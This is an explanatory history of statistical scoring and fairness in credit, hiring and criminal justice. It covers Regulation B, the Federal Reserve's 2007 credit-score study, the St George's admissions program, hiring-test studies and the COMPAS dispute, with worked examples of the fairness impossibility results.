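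The act's supporters wanted lenders to judge people as individuals. Representative Leonor Sullivan said a lender should look at a person's creditworthiness and not treat people "as statistics of loss experience among a class of debtors". Taken literally, her standard would have ruled out scoring, because a score is a statistic about how similar debtors have behaved.

The retailer Montgomery Ward, a Fair Isaac customer since 1960, defended credit scoring in a paper that called it "objective and dynamic". Its 26 scorecards allowed about half a trillion combinations of answers, and its assistant corporate credit manager, Richard Cremer, said that "no single characteristic can be the sole determinant for credit denial". A factor received weight only if it helped separate good accounts from bad. If 60% of both groups were men, for example, sex would receive no weight.

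Cremer's argument answers the charge that scoring excludes whole classes of people, as some lenders did when they refused everyone over a certain age. It is weaker for applicants near the threshold, where one answer can still decide the outcome. In the example above, the applicant with −17 points would have scored −1 as a homeowner, with odds of about 46 to 1, and the bank would have accepted the application.

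Age caused the most difficulty. Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank, withdrew a credit service from customers when they reached 63, and retired people with savings and no debts wrote to complain about refusals. Montgomery Ward wanted to keep using age wherever the data showed that it mattered. Arthur Flemming, chairman of the US Commission on Civil Rights, replied that older people deserved to be treated as individuals even if a study found them slightly riskier. He objected to judging a person by the record of a group, so agreeing on the figures would not have settled the dispute.

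Fair Isaac had its own evidence on race. A former employee told Poon about a project in about 1970 for Household Finance, a lender that recorded race on its forms. When an executive said that Black customers were worse payers, Earl Isaac, the firm's co-founder, had his staff build one scorecard with race and one without, and the results were identical. Poon takes this as proof that the lender's existing customers repaid at the same rate whatever their race. But race would also have added nothing if other answers on the form were proxies for it.

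Congress kept the ban on the listed traits for both scorecards and loan officers, with an exception for age. In Poon's account, Fair Isaac lost the argument that a scientific method should be allowed to use any predictive factor, but scoring still prevailed in practice because it was the easiest method for a lender to defend. A scorecard lists its factors, so a lender can show that race is not among them. *An Examination of the Conceptual Issues Involved in Developing Credit Scoring Models*, a 1981 paper from the Chicago Federal Reserve, attributed lenders' interest in scoring partly to growing concern about discrimination.

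### Regulation B's two classes

The Federal Reserve Board put the act into effect through Regulation B, which divides methods of judging applicants into two classes. One consists of credit scoring systems that are "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". Everything else is a "judgmental" system. Braunstein (2010), in *Credit scoring*, testimony to Congress by the Board's director of consumer affairs, sets out four tests for the first class:

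1. The system uses data that compare creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonable period.
2. Its purpose is to assess applicants' credit risk for legitimate business reasons, such as limiting losses from bad debts.
3. Its developers built and validated it with accepted statistical methods.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically by the same standards.

A system that passes may use age as a predictive factor, as long as age does not count against anyone aged 62 or over. In a judgmental system, a lender may consider age only to interpret other information, such as when a young applicant's short time in a job reflects a recent start at work. Neither kind of system may use race, sex or the other prohibited traits.

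According to the Federal Reserve Board's official commentary, the four tests are criteria that a credit scoring system must meet "in order to use age as a predictive factor", though people often describe them as a requirement for every credit score. A lender may use a score that fails them, but the system then counts as judgmental in law, even if a computer makes every decision. This describes the rules as they stood before regulators changed Regulation B in 2026.

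The tests had more influence in practice than their legal role suggests. Braunstein said that few lenders used age, but that examiners still treated the standard as a benchmark for scoring systems. She added that there was "a greater degree of confidence" that a validated system was predictive and had no disparate impact. Yet none of the four tests compares results by race or sex. A scorecard could pass them all while rejecting one group far more often than another, and if the groups' repayment rates differed, greater accuracy might widen the gap.

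The commentary was more careful, saying that scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively" and so avoid disparate treatment, but warning that neutral factors could still be challenged under the effects test, the credit-law term for disparate impact.

There is some evidence that regulators examined generic credit scores less closely than lenders' own models. Bhide (2017) quotes guidance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, telling examiners that they need no more information about the scoring system when a lender uses a generic score. A lender that built its own model could face questions about whether inputs such as wealth or education were correlated with race. Braunstein described a stricter practice at the Federal Reserve, where examiners looked for proxies and could direct a bank to get details from an outside developer. Bhide's example therefore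 shows a gap in one agency's guidance, not necessarily in practice elsewhere.

Critics continued to object that scoring was arbitrary. Capon (1978), in *Discrimination in Screening of Credit Applicants*, argued that a points system could be objective and still let lenders discriminate arbitrarily against individuals. In 1982 he criticised scorecards for using whatever correlated with default, without any explanation of why it should. Some legislators had shared this concern and wanted lenders to use factors with an understandable connection to repayment.

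A lender could argue that a prediction can be right without an explanation, and Meehl's comparisons support that. But an explanation also gives a refused applicant something to correct or dispute, and gives the lender some reason to expect the pattern to last.

### Bureau scores and mortgages

In the 1980s Fair Isaac and a rival, Management Decision Systems, began to sell scores built entirely from the files of credit bureaus, the companies that collect people's borrowing and payment records. Thousands of lenders could now use the same score without any first-hand knowledge of the applicant. These scores left out income and occupation, which strengthened the impression that they measured conduct rather than social position. Fair Isaac, now called FICO, still makes that case on its consumer website, myFICO, where it says that scores focus less on "who the applicant is" and more on behaviour.

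Rice and Swesnik (2014) dispute the distinction. They argue that a credit record also reflects the kinds of lender and loan available to a person, and that decades of housing discrimination left Black and white Americans with different choices. In the 1930s a federal agency drew maps that marked communities of colour as high-risk. Someone whose only option is an expensive loan may miss a payment that a borrower with a cheaper loan would make, and the credit bureau records a missed payment.

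Mortgage lenders adopted credit scoring late. In 1995 Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys home loans from lenders, wrote to them recommending FICO scores. Its dividing line of 660 came to separate prime from subprime loans. According to Kiviat, Freddie Mac wanted to make decisions more consistent and fair, and the letter surprised Fair Isaac, the company that produced the scores. Automated underwriting, in which software assesses a mortgage application, then made the scores a routine part of mortgage lending.

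Lenders also began to use scores to set prices. People whom loan officers would once have refused could now borrow at higher rates, which widened access but also supported the growth of subprime lending. Investors treated scores as evidence of the quality of mortgages they had never seen. When house prices fell, the scores did not predict how those loans would perform, because conditions no longer resembled those in the data used to build the scores.

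### The Federal Reserve's 2007 study

The law generally prohibited lenders from recording an applicant's race except for mortgages. This kept race out of the scoring models, but it also meant that few researchers had the data to check scores for racial differences. In 2003 Congress ordered a study, which the Federal Reserve Board published as its *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007).

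The Board's staff had anonymous credit records from June 2003 for 301,536 people. The Social Security Administration supplied their race or ethnicity, sex, age and national origin. A second set of records, from December 2004, showed who had become seriously late on a debt in the 18 months between.

The staff converted each score to a rank from 1 to 100, with 50 as the median. On one commercial score, the average was 54.8 for Asian people, 54.0 for non-Hispanic white people, 38.2 for Hispanic people and 25.6 for Black people. People under 30 averaged 34.3, and those 62 or over 68.1. Men and women had very similar scores. Adjusting for age, sex, marital status and neighbourhood characteristics, including an estimate of income, removed more than half of the gap between Black and white people and about three-quarters of the gap between Hispanic and white people.

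Within every group, people with higher scores were less likely to default, but the same score did not mean quite the same risk in every group. Black borrowers fell seriously behind more often than other people with the same score, while Asian borrowers and recent immigrants did so less often. The scores therefore underestimated how well recent immigrants would repay. They overestimated how well Black borrowers as a group would repay, the opposite of what critics of scoring might expect.

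Differences in loan terms and interest rates explained almost none of this. The staff had no data on each person's wealth or employment history, which might have explained more. They also had repayment data only for people who had obtained credit.

Black borrowers paid higher interest rates than white borrowers in every loan category the staff could measure. The gap shrank but did not disappear after the staff adjusted for score, lender, loan type, amount and location. Estimated refusal rates were also somewhat higher for Black and Hispanic people than for white people with the same scores. These gaps alone do not prove discrimination, because lenders also consider factors that the records did not contain, such as down payments.

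### The test for proxies

The staff could not examine the components of a commercial model, so they built their own from 312 characteristics in the credit files. Their model used 19 of them and predicted about as well as the industry's scores. They then refitted its weights using only data on non-Hispanic white people.

An invented example shows why this can expose a proxy. Suppose 5% of one group and 15% of another default, and having an account with a certain lender makes no difference to the default rate within either group. If the second group makes up half of the account holders but only a tenth of everyone else, 10% of account holders default, compared with 6% of other people. A model fitted to everyone will therefore penalise having the account, while a model fitted to the first group alone will give it no weight, because 5% of that group default with or without it.

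When the Board refitted the model on white people alone, the model's accuracy and the average score of each racial group barely changed. The results were much the same when it used everyone but included race as a separate factor while fitting the weights. Removing one characteristic at a time usually moved a group's average by a point or less. The exception was the average age of a person's accounts. Removing it raised scores by 5.4 points for people under 30 and 6.7 points for recent immigrants, among those with no serious payment problems on file.

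This is good evidence that the model's inputs were not simply standing in for race. It does not answer Rice and Swesnik's argument, because an input can predict default among white people and still reflect unequal opportunities. If low savings lead to missed payments in every group, missed payments will pass the test, and a group with less wealth will still have lower scores. The staff also fitted and tested the model on the same people, because they thought the sample too small to divide.

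The Board's report said that scoring "promotes consistency and objectivity in credit evaluation" because the law excludes personal traits from the models and developers choose factors with a proven relation to repayment. The Board could not compare lending before and after the introduction of scoring to test whether scores were also less biased than loan officers, because lenders had been using them for too long. Researchers later compared newer lending models with loan officers directly.

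The Board had indirect evidence on who had benefited. Household surveys from 1983 to 2004 showed that borrowing had risen in almost every group, which fits the view that scoring made credit easier to get. But differences between groups in their use of credit had mostly "changed only slightly" or even "widened", and the Board found no clear sign that scoring had especially helped groups that had previously borrowed less. Deregulation and other economic changes over the same years make it hard to say what scoring contributed.

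The Board also judged that a statistically sound model was "likely to have a sufficient business rationale" for its inputs. In a disparate-impact case, such a rationale would meet the lender's main burden once a challenger had shown that the model disadvantaged a protected group. The Board named two remaining grounds for a challenge: that another model could achieve the same business goal with less discriminatory effect, or that an input predicted default mainly by acting as a proxy for membership in a protected group. Proving either would require knowing how the model worked, and the Board acknowledged that the companies selling scores disclosed only general information about them.

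## Hiring tests and résumé-scoring software, 1971 to 2021

The effects test in credit law came from an employment case, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had long kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department. After the Civil Rights Act outlawed that, the company required a high school diploma or a pass in a standardised intelligence test for its better jobs. It said it wanted to raise the overall quality of its workforce and did not intend to discriminate, according to the Bill of Rights Institute's *Griggs v. Duke Power, 1971*. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

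In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the company. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that employers could not keep tests "neutral on their face, and even neutral in terms of intent" if the tests preserved the results of earlier discrimination. Under the decision, it was no longer enough for an employer to apply the same test to everyone and mean no harm if the test created "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and was unrelated to ability to do the job.

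Under the ruling, a company could still keep a test that excluded more Black applicants than white ones if it could show that the test was related to job performance. This gave employers a legal reason to collect data. In 1978 federal agencies added a rule of thumb for deciding when a test needed such a justification. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's, regulators generally treat that as evidence of adverse impact. An employer that hires 30% of white applicants and 21% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.7, which is below the 0.8 threshold.

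### The admissions program at St George's

A few years later, St George's Hospital Medical School in London automated part of its selection. It received 2,000 to 2,500 applications a year for 150 places. Its assessors rejected about three-quarters of applicants on the written form alone, and roughly 70% of those they interviewed got an offer, so most of the selection happened on paper. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and an assessor himself, studied how he and his colleagues sifted the forms and wrote a program to imitate the process. He mainly wanted to save time, but he also hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors.

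In 1979 the school had both the program and the panel assess that year's applicants, and their results matched 90 to 95% of the time. Administrators took this as proof that the program could replace the assessors, and by 1982 it did all the initial screening.

Agreement with the panel could not show that the program was fair. If the assessors were prejudiced, a program that shared their prejudices would agree with them more often than one that did not. Franglen's program was similar to Goldberg's models of psychologists, which removed the random variation in each judge's decisions but kept the bias.

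The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth and classed each applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". Lower scores were better. A non-European name could add 15 points to an applicant's score, and being female added three on average. In November 1986 Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, saw an administrator, William Evans, entering applications and asked him to change one applicant's details. The applicant scored 19 as a white man, which meant an interview, and 37 as a non-white woman, which meant rejection. Collier (2020), in *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, gives these two scores from memory, but the difference of 18 points matches the 15 and three points combined.

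Other people at the school had known for years. Evans had complained in 1984, and his manager had told him to keep the matter confidential. Staff reviewing the program internally noticed that names and birthplaces counted, but Franglen assured them that the rules came from data on past admissions and would make only a marginal difference. This was the usual argument for neutrality, but the data consisted of the panel's opinions. When Collier wrote to the dean to ask how the school chose its students, the dean replied that Collier would not understand the program.

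Collier and a colleague, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced Britain's race relations law. In February 1988 the commission found that St George's had directly discriminated on racial grounds. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), published in the *British Medical Journal*, reported that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants each year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or race. The commission decided against serving a formal notice on the school, which scrapped the program and offered places to three people it had rejected.

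Until then St George's had looked better than its rivals, because about 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) explains why the problem didn't show in these figures. Some 37% of non-Caucasian students at St George's had got the grades they needed but entered through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill empty places after exam results come out. The share among Caucasian students was 11%.

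The program probably left selection about as prejudiced as before, but it also provided proof of that prejudice. Burke and Collier had already published a survey of students' names that suggested discrimination at several London medical schools. Such a survey cannot show why a particular applicant failed, and assessors can always give another reason. Anyone using the program could edit two entries and see the score change, and the commission could read the weights.

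This is an advantage of written rules over private judgement, but at St George's nobody used it for four years. Lowry and Macpherson report that many of the staff did not know what the program contained, and that those who did failed to report the bias. According to IEEE Spectrum, the commission found that many of them regarded the program as unquestionable.

### Job tests and minority hiring

St George's had copied its assessors' decisions. Employers can also screen applicants with a test that researchers have checked against later job performance, and the results are more favourable. The main worry in the United States was that such tests would reduce minority hiring, because Black and Hispanic applicants score lower on average on many of them.

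In *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, Autor and Scarborough (2004) studied a national retailer whose 1,363 stores replaced a short paper form with a computerised application between June 1999 and June 2000. The new application included a 100-question personality test, and managers received each applicant's score as a colour: red for the lowest quarter, yellow for the next quarter and green for the top half. Managers still interviewed applicants and made the hiring decisions, but the company strongly discouraged them from hiring anyone with a red score, and fewer than 1% of hires had one. Because the stores adopted the test at different times, Autor and Scarborough could use records of 33,924 hires to compare stores that had the test with stores that did not yet have it.

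People hired with the test stayed 10 to 12% longer. Black applicants scored 0.19 standard deviations below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants 0.12 below, which could have reduced minority hiring, but the estimated change in each group's share of hires was under half a percentage point and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Average time in the job rose by about 23 days for both Black and white hires.

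Autor and Scarborough's explanation is that a test changes the racial mix of hires mainly when it rates a group lower or higher than the managers did. If the test and the managers rate a group about equally, the test mostly helps managers choose better people within each group. By itself, the unchanged mix shows only that the test was no more biased than the managers, since two equally prejudiced methods would also have left it unchanged.

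Autor and Scarborough also simulated six combinations of biased and unbiased tests and interviews. Only the combination in which both were unbiased fitted the data. This stronger conclusion depends on treating time in the job as a measure of ability. Before the test, white hires stayed about 45 days longer than Black hires, and the simulations could reproduce that gap only if white applicants were more productive on average or if interviews strongly favoured Black applicants. But how long someone stays also depends partly on the workplace. When they compared people within the same store, racial differences in tenure shrank by about 40%, because minority workers more often had jobs in stores where everybody left quickly.

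The data came from Unicru, the company that sold the test, and Scarborough worked for its parent company. Their agreement required only that the conclusions be factually accurate.

### Managers who overrule the score

The retailer's managers could hire whomever they liked. Goldberg's study had left open whether people with extra information should overrule a formula. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied managers who had such information from résumés and interviews.

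One study covered nearly 266,000 hires at 15 firms, all for the same kind of low-skilled service job. It could not name the job but compared it to data entry or call-centre work. A testing company had matched applicants' answers to their later performance and used the patterns to rate new applicants green, yellow or red. Introducing the test made workers stay in the job about a quarter longer.

To measure how often each manager went against the test, Hoffman and colleagues counted every pair in which the manager hired an applicant with a worse colour while one with a better colour went without a job. They divided this count by the largest possible number of such pairs. Suppose four green and three yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The yellow applicant was hired over three greens, making three exceptions. Hiring two yellows would have made eight, the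 most possible, so the exception rate is 3/8, or 0.375. The average rate in the study was 0.22.

Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed in the job about 6% less time, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants. If managers made exceptions only when they had spotted something useful, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers.

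Some of this has an innocent explanation. Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had said no would appear to have ignored the test. They therefore also looked at applicants whom managers had passed over one month and hired later. Once hired, greens who had been passed over for a red applicant stayed about 14% longer than the red one did, and yellows about 12% longer. Greens who had been passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer, although that estimate was imprecise.

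Data on output per hour, available for about a quarter of hires, gave no sign that the managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster work.

This is strong evidence that managers should overrule a test less often, at least for simple jobs done alone. It isn't evidence about discrimination, because Hoffman and colleagues did not report the race or sex of the people hired, and their definition of bias covers anything that leads a manager away from the firm's interests, including overconfidence.

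### Past hires or later performance

The program at St George's and the test in Hoffman and colleagues' study were both based on patterns in records, but the records were of different things. A model trained on past selections learns what recruiters liked, while one trained on performance learns what the employer chose to measure after hiring, and the two can differ widely.

| | Elite colleges | Other colleges |
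|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chosen for interview by recruiters | 500 | 50 |
| Passed the interview | 100 | 15 |

Two models built from the same data rank applicants in opposite orders because they predict different things. The model that predicts whom recruiters will interview gives an applicant from an elite college a 50% chance and anyone else 5%, while the model that predicts who will pass the interview gives them 20% and 30%.

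The second model, like a scorecard built only from approved loans, can learn only from the applicants whom recruiters let through, so it matters how they chose the 50 from other colleges. The 30% pass rate is a poor guide to the other 950 if recruiters picked only the most outstanding, but a much better one if they were tired or inconsistent and let some through almost by accident. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, turned this into a general theory. Noise in human decisions works like a small experiment, and an algorithm can remove the bias in past decisions only if those decisions were noisy enough. Otherwise it will "codify or exacerbate" the bias.

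Cowgill then ran a field experiment with a company recruiting software engineers. Applicants who scored above a model's threshold were randomly assigned to an automatic interview or the usual human screening. Candidates selected by the model whom screeners would have rejected were 14% more likely to pass the interview and get an offer than candidates selected by both. They were also 18% more likely to accept. The interviewers did not know how candidates had been selected. Many of the candidates whom the screeners undervalued came from less prestigious colleges or had no employee referral.

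Amazon's experience shows what can happen with the other kind of record. From 2014 its engineers built software to rate résumés, using ten years of applications, most of them from men. Reuters reported in 2018 that the software marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in the captain of a women's chess club, and those of graduates of two women's colleges, because these terms were proxies for sex. Engineers neutralised the terms they had found but could not be sure they had found them all, and the company gave up on the project. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. If so, the case shows how such models can go wrong but is not evidence that applicants were harmed.

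Performance records also reflect values. The firms that Hoffman and colleagues studied cared about turnover because they paid for weeks of training and the median worker left after 99 days. If a model predicts tenure, someone who does excellent work but soon leaves for a better job counts as a poor hire. A model that predicts supervisors' ratings would instead give higher scores to the kind of workers supervisors like. An employer has good reason to choose either target, but an applicant with a long commute or an ill parent might choose differently.

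### Interviewing people to learn about them

A model can also go looking for the information that recruiters never collected. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) describes a résumé-screening algorithm that does this by giving extra credit for uncertainty:

score = estimated chance of being hired + bonus for uncertainty

Suppose the model estimates one applicant's chance at 12%, with a margin of one percentage point, because its data include hundreds of similar people. It estimates another's at 9%, with a margin of six points, because its data include very few. Under a conventional model, the first applicant gets the interview. Adding a bonus equal to the margin raises the scores to 13% and 15%, so the second applicant gets it instead. The result of that interview then narrows the margin for similar applicants, so the bonus fades unless they do well.

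Li, Raymond and Bergman tested the method on nearly 90,000 applications that one Fortune 500 company had received over 40 months for professional jobs. According to MIT Sloan, the company rejected about 95% of applicants on their résumés. Conventional models picked candidates who were more likely to be hired than those the company's recruiters picked, but they selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. The exploring model's candidates were also more likely to be hired than the recruiters' were, and the model made the group of interviewees more diverse.

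The comparison holds the company and its records fixed. Both learned systems were more accurate than the people they might replace, but they moved minority hiring in opposite directions, so even at one firm, whether an algorithm helps or hurts minority applicants depends on which algorithm it is. Someone also has to set the size of the bonus, which determines how many promising applicants of familiar kinds lose an interview so that the company can learn about unfamiliar ones.

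The test had two limitations. First, it was a simulation on past data, and the company knew the outcomes only for people it had interviewed, so the researchers had to estimate them for everyone else. Second, "quality" meant eventually being hired, so any prejudice among interviewers would remain in the target.

### What the software companies promised

By the late 2010s, dozens of companies were selling games, questionnaires and video interviews that scored applicants automatically. Manish Raghavan, Solon Barocas, Jon Kleinberg and Karen Levy examined the public claims of 18 of these companies in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2020). Most mentioned bias on their websites, often contrasting their product with prejudiced human recruiters, but few explained what they meant by the term or published evidence that their assessments worked.

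Those that did explain usually relied on the four-fifths rule. A developer would train a model, compare the pass rates of different groups, remove the inputs that contributed most to any gap, and train it again. This can reduce disparate impact, and few employers ever tested their own interviewers in a similar way. However, the developer has decided to give up some predictive inputs for more equal results. That may well be the right decision, but it contradicts the claim that the weights come only from data.

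An assessment can also pass the four-fifths rule without measuring anything, as a lottery would. In *Griggs*, the Court had considered both exclusion and job-relatedness, but the companies' claims about bias mostly concerned exclusion.

HireVue sold automated video interviews, and its software scored applicants partly on their facial movements. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that the company's practices were unfair and deceptive. It argued that HireVue had not shown its assessments to be accurate or unbiased, and that the company used facial recognition while denying it.

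In January 2021 HireVue, which had scored many people on their faces, announced that it had stopped using facial analysis. It said its research had found that the visual data no longer added much to what it could predict from applicants' words. In the same announcement, it quoted an outside audit as finding that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". But the audit had looked at only one type of assessment, for people early in their careers, so it could not support such a broad statement. Later that year, before employers began to use language models to read applications, New York City passed a law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools.

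It is harder to establish how much these promises influenced buyers. St George's mainly wanted to save time and only secondarily hoped for more consistent decisions, although administrators handed over the whole first round because the program's results agreed with the panel's. The employers in two studies of hiring tests wanted a cheaper and more stable workforce. The retailer in Autor and Scarborough's study bought its test because managers thought too many workers were leaving. The testing company in Hoffman and colleagues' study stressed lower turnover in its marketing, and its clients let managers ignore the scores.

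## The dispute over COMPAS, 2016 to 2018

Outsiders could seldom check the hiring companies' claims, because the companies and their clients kept the data private. Arrest and court records are easier to get, and in 2016 journalists used Florida's open-records laws to test COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates a defendant's risk of committing another crime. Their findings started an argument about what makes a score biased, and researchers soon proved that more data could not settle it.

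### How COMPAS works

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, sells the software. Courts had used it to assess more than a million people since 1998, according to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

The questionnaire has 137 items, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. Some cover past offences. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, a paper on risk tools, cites two others, on whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. No item covers race, but several answers could be proxies for race or poverty, such as how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage.

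Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, set out the formula for violent reoffending from Northpointe's documentation. The software first turns groups of answers into subscales and then adds everything up:

raw score = −(w₁ × age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × vocational and educational problems) + (w₅ × history of non-compliance)

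Each w is a weight that Northpointe keeps secret. The software then compares the raw score with those of a local population and gives the defendant a number from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The number ranks the defendant against that population, so a 7 does not mean a 70% chance of reoffending.

It is unclear how far COMPAS counts as a learned system. Rudin and colleagues describe it as the product of years of sociological research rather than modern machine learning, and outsiders do not know how far Northpointe fitted the weights to data. But people still defend such tools as neutral. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues contrast "objective" risk assessment with an older way of making decisions, based on "gut feeling" and often on prejudice.

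### ProPublica's test and Northpointe's reply

ProPublica, an American non-profit news organisation, obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that reporters kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, matched them by name and date of birth to criminal records up to April 2016, and looked for new arrests within two years, not counting traffic tickets.

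For the comparison that became famous, they used 7,214 people with two years of records and treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. About 65% of the predictions were right. The table gives the results by race.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Had a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those with a score of 5 or more, share with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |
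| Of those with no new arrest, share with a score of 5 or more (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Of those with a new arrest, share with a score of 4 or less (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica focused on the last two rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score. Critics said that 5 was too low a cut-off, but when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more, the gap widened, and the false positive rate for Black defendants was about three times the rate for white defendants.

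Northpointe analysed the same data, and equivant's *Response to ProPublica* said that the company "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Its argument rested on the third row, which shows that Black and white defendants whom COMPAS flagged reoffended at about the same rate, a property statisticians call predictive parity. Other researchers found that the ten-point score was also roughly calibrated by race.

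ProPublica's data contained errors, but they do not explain the disagreement. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had applied its two-year limit correctly to people without a new arrest but not to people with one, and so had kept too many reoffenders. This inflated the first two percentages in each column but did not change the false positive and false negative rates.

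ProPublica's second piece of evidence was a regression that controlled for age, sex, criminal history and later arrests. It found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white ones to score 5 or more. Rudin and colleagues argue that this analysis misjudged the role of age. In their reconstruction, the score falls steeply with each year of age among young adults and more gently after that, although Northpointe's documentation describes a straight line. Once they subtracted this curve, COMPAS scores no longer clearly depended on race. They could not confirm the curve, because only Northpointe knows the formula.

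### Why both could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that ProPublica's gap follows from Northpointe's defence whenever two groups reoffend at different rates. The proof is one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people who do not reoffend whom the score flags.
- p is the share of the whole group who reoffend.
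- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the score misses.

The equation uses only counts of people, so it does not depend on how the score works. Suppose that 50% of one group of 1,000 people and 30% of another reoffend, and that in each group 60% of those flagged reoffend and the score misses 40% of reoffenders.

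| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend, and the score misses them | 200 | 120 |
| Reoffend, and the score flags them | 300 | 180 |
| Total flagged, if 60% of them reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

The equation gives the same answers: 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.40 for group A, and 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.17 for group B. Group A has more reoffenders, so the score flags more people there. Because the same proportion of flags are mistaken in both groups, group A has more mistaken flags, and they fall on a smaller number of people who will not reoffend.

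If PPV and FNR had been at Broward County's overall levels for both races (61% and 37%), the same equation would give false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The actual rates were 45% and 23%, so most of the gap follows from the difference in re-arrest rates.

A county could close the gap in false positive rates in two ways, each with a drawback. Chouldechova calculated that to bring the Black false positive rate down to the white one while keeping predictive parity, COMPAS would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. The county could instead set a higher cut-off for Black defendants, which Chouldechova thinks may be preferable in some cases. Two people with the same score would then be treated differently because of their race, which is disparate treatment.

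Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that needs no cut-off. They considered three conditions on a score that gives each person a probability:

1. Within each group, of the people who get a score of, say, 30%, 30% reoffend.
2. People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
3. People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

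They proved that no score can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same reoffending rate. The first condition makes a group's average score equal to its reoffending rate, p. If reoffenders average x and everyone else averages y, then px + (1 − p)y = p, so y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p). In a group where half reoffend, y = 1 − x. In a group where 30% reoffend, y = 0.43 × (1 − x). The second and third conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, and both equations can then hold only if x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction. If the groups have equal rates, giving everyone the same score, p, meets all three conditions, but that score would be no use to a judge. A score can come close to meeting all three only when prediction is close to perfect or the rates are close to equal.

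The theorem also applies to probabilities estimated by people. A judge whose estimates were right on average for both groups would have the same kind of gap as COMPAS, so the gap alone cannot show that the software is more biased than the judge it advises.

Some researchers conclude that false positive rates are a poor test of bias. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. It can produce that result only if Black and white defendants differ in age, and few people would call it racist to treat 20-year-olds as riskier than 50-year-olds.

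But the harm to the people concerned is the same whatever causes the gap. Chouldechova calculates it for a simple sentencing rule that adds a fixed penalty when a defendant is flagged. If the penalty were 12 months, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve 12 × (0.45 − 0.23), or about 2.6 months, more on average than white defendants who would not have reoffended. The difference in false positive rates persisted among people with few or no previous offences. Where a high score brings help instead of punishment, the same gap might be an advantage.

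### Lay people against the software

While ProPublica and Northpointe argued about errors by race, Julia Dressel, a Dartmouth student, and Hany Farid, a computer science professor there, asked whether COMPAS predicted better than people. They recruited 400 participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed each one 50 short descriptions of Broward defendants. Each description gave seven facts about the defendant's sex, age, current charge and earlier offences.

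Individual participants were right 62% of the time on average. When Dressel and Farid pooled the answers of 20 people for each defendant, accuracy rose to 67%, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS. The seven facts did not include race, yet the participants and COMPAS both had false positive rates of close to 40% for Black defendants and under 30% for white ones, according to Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* Dressel and Farid also fitted a model to just two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, and it did about as well as COMPAS.

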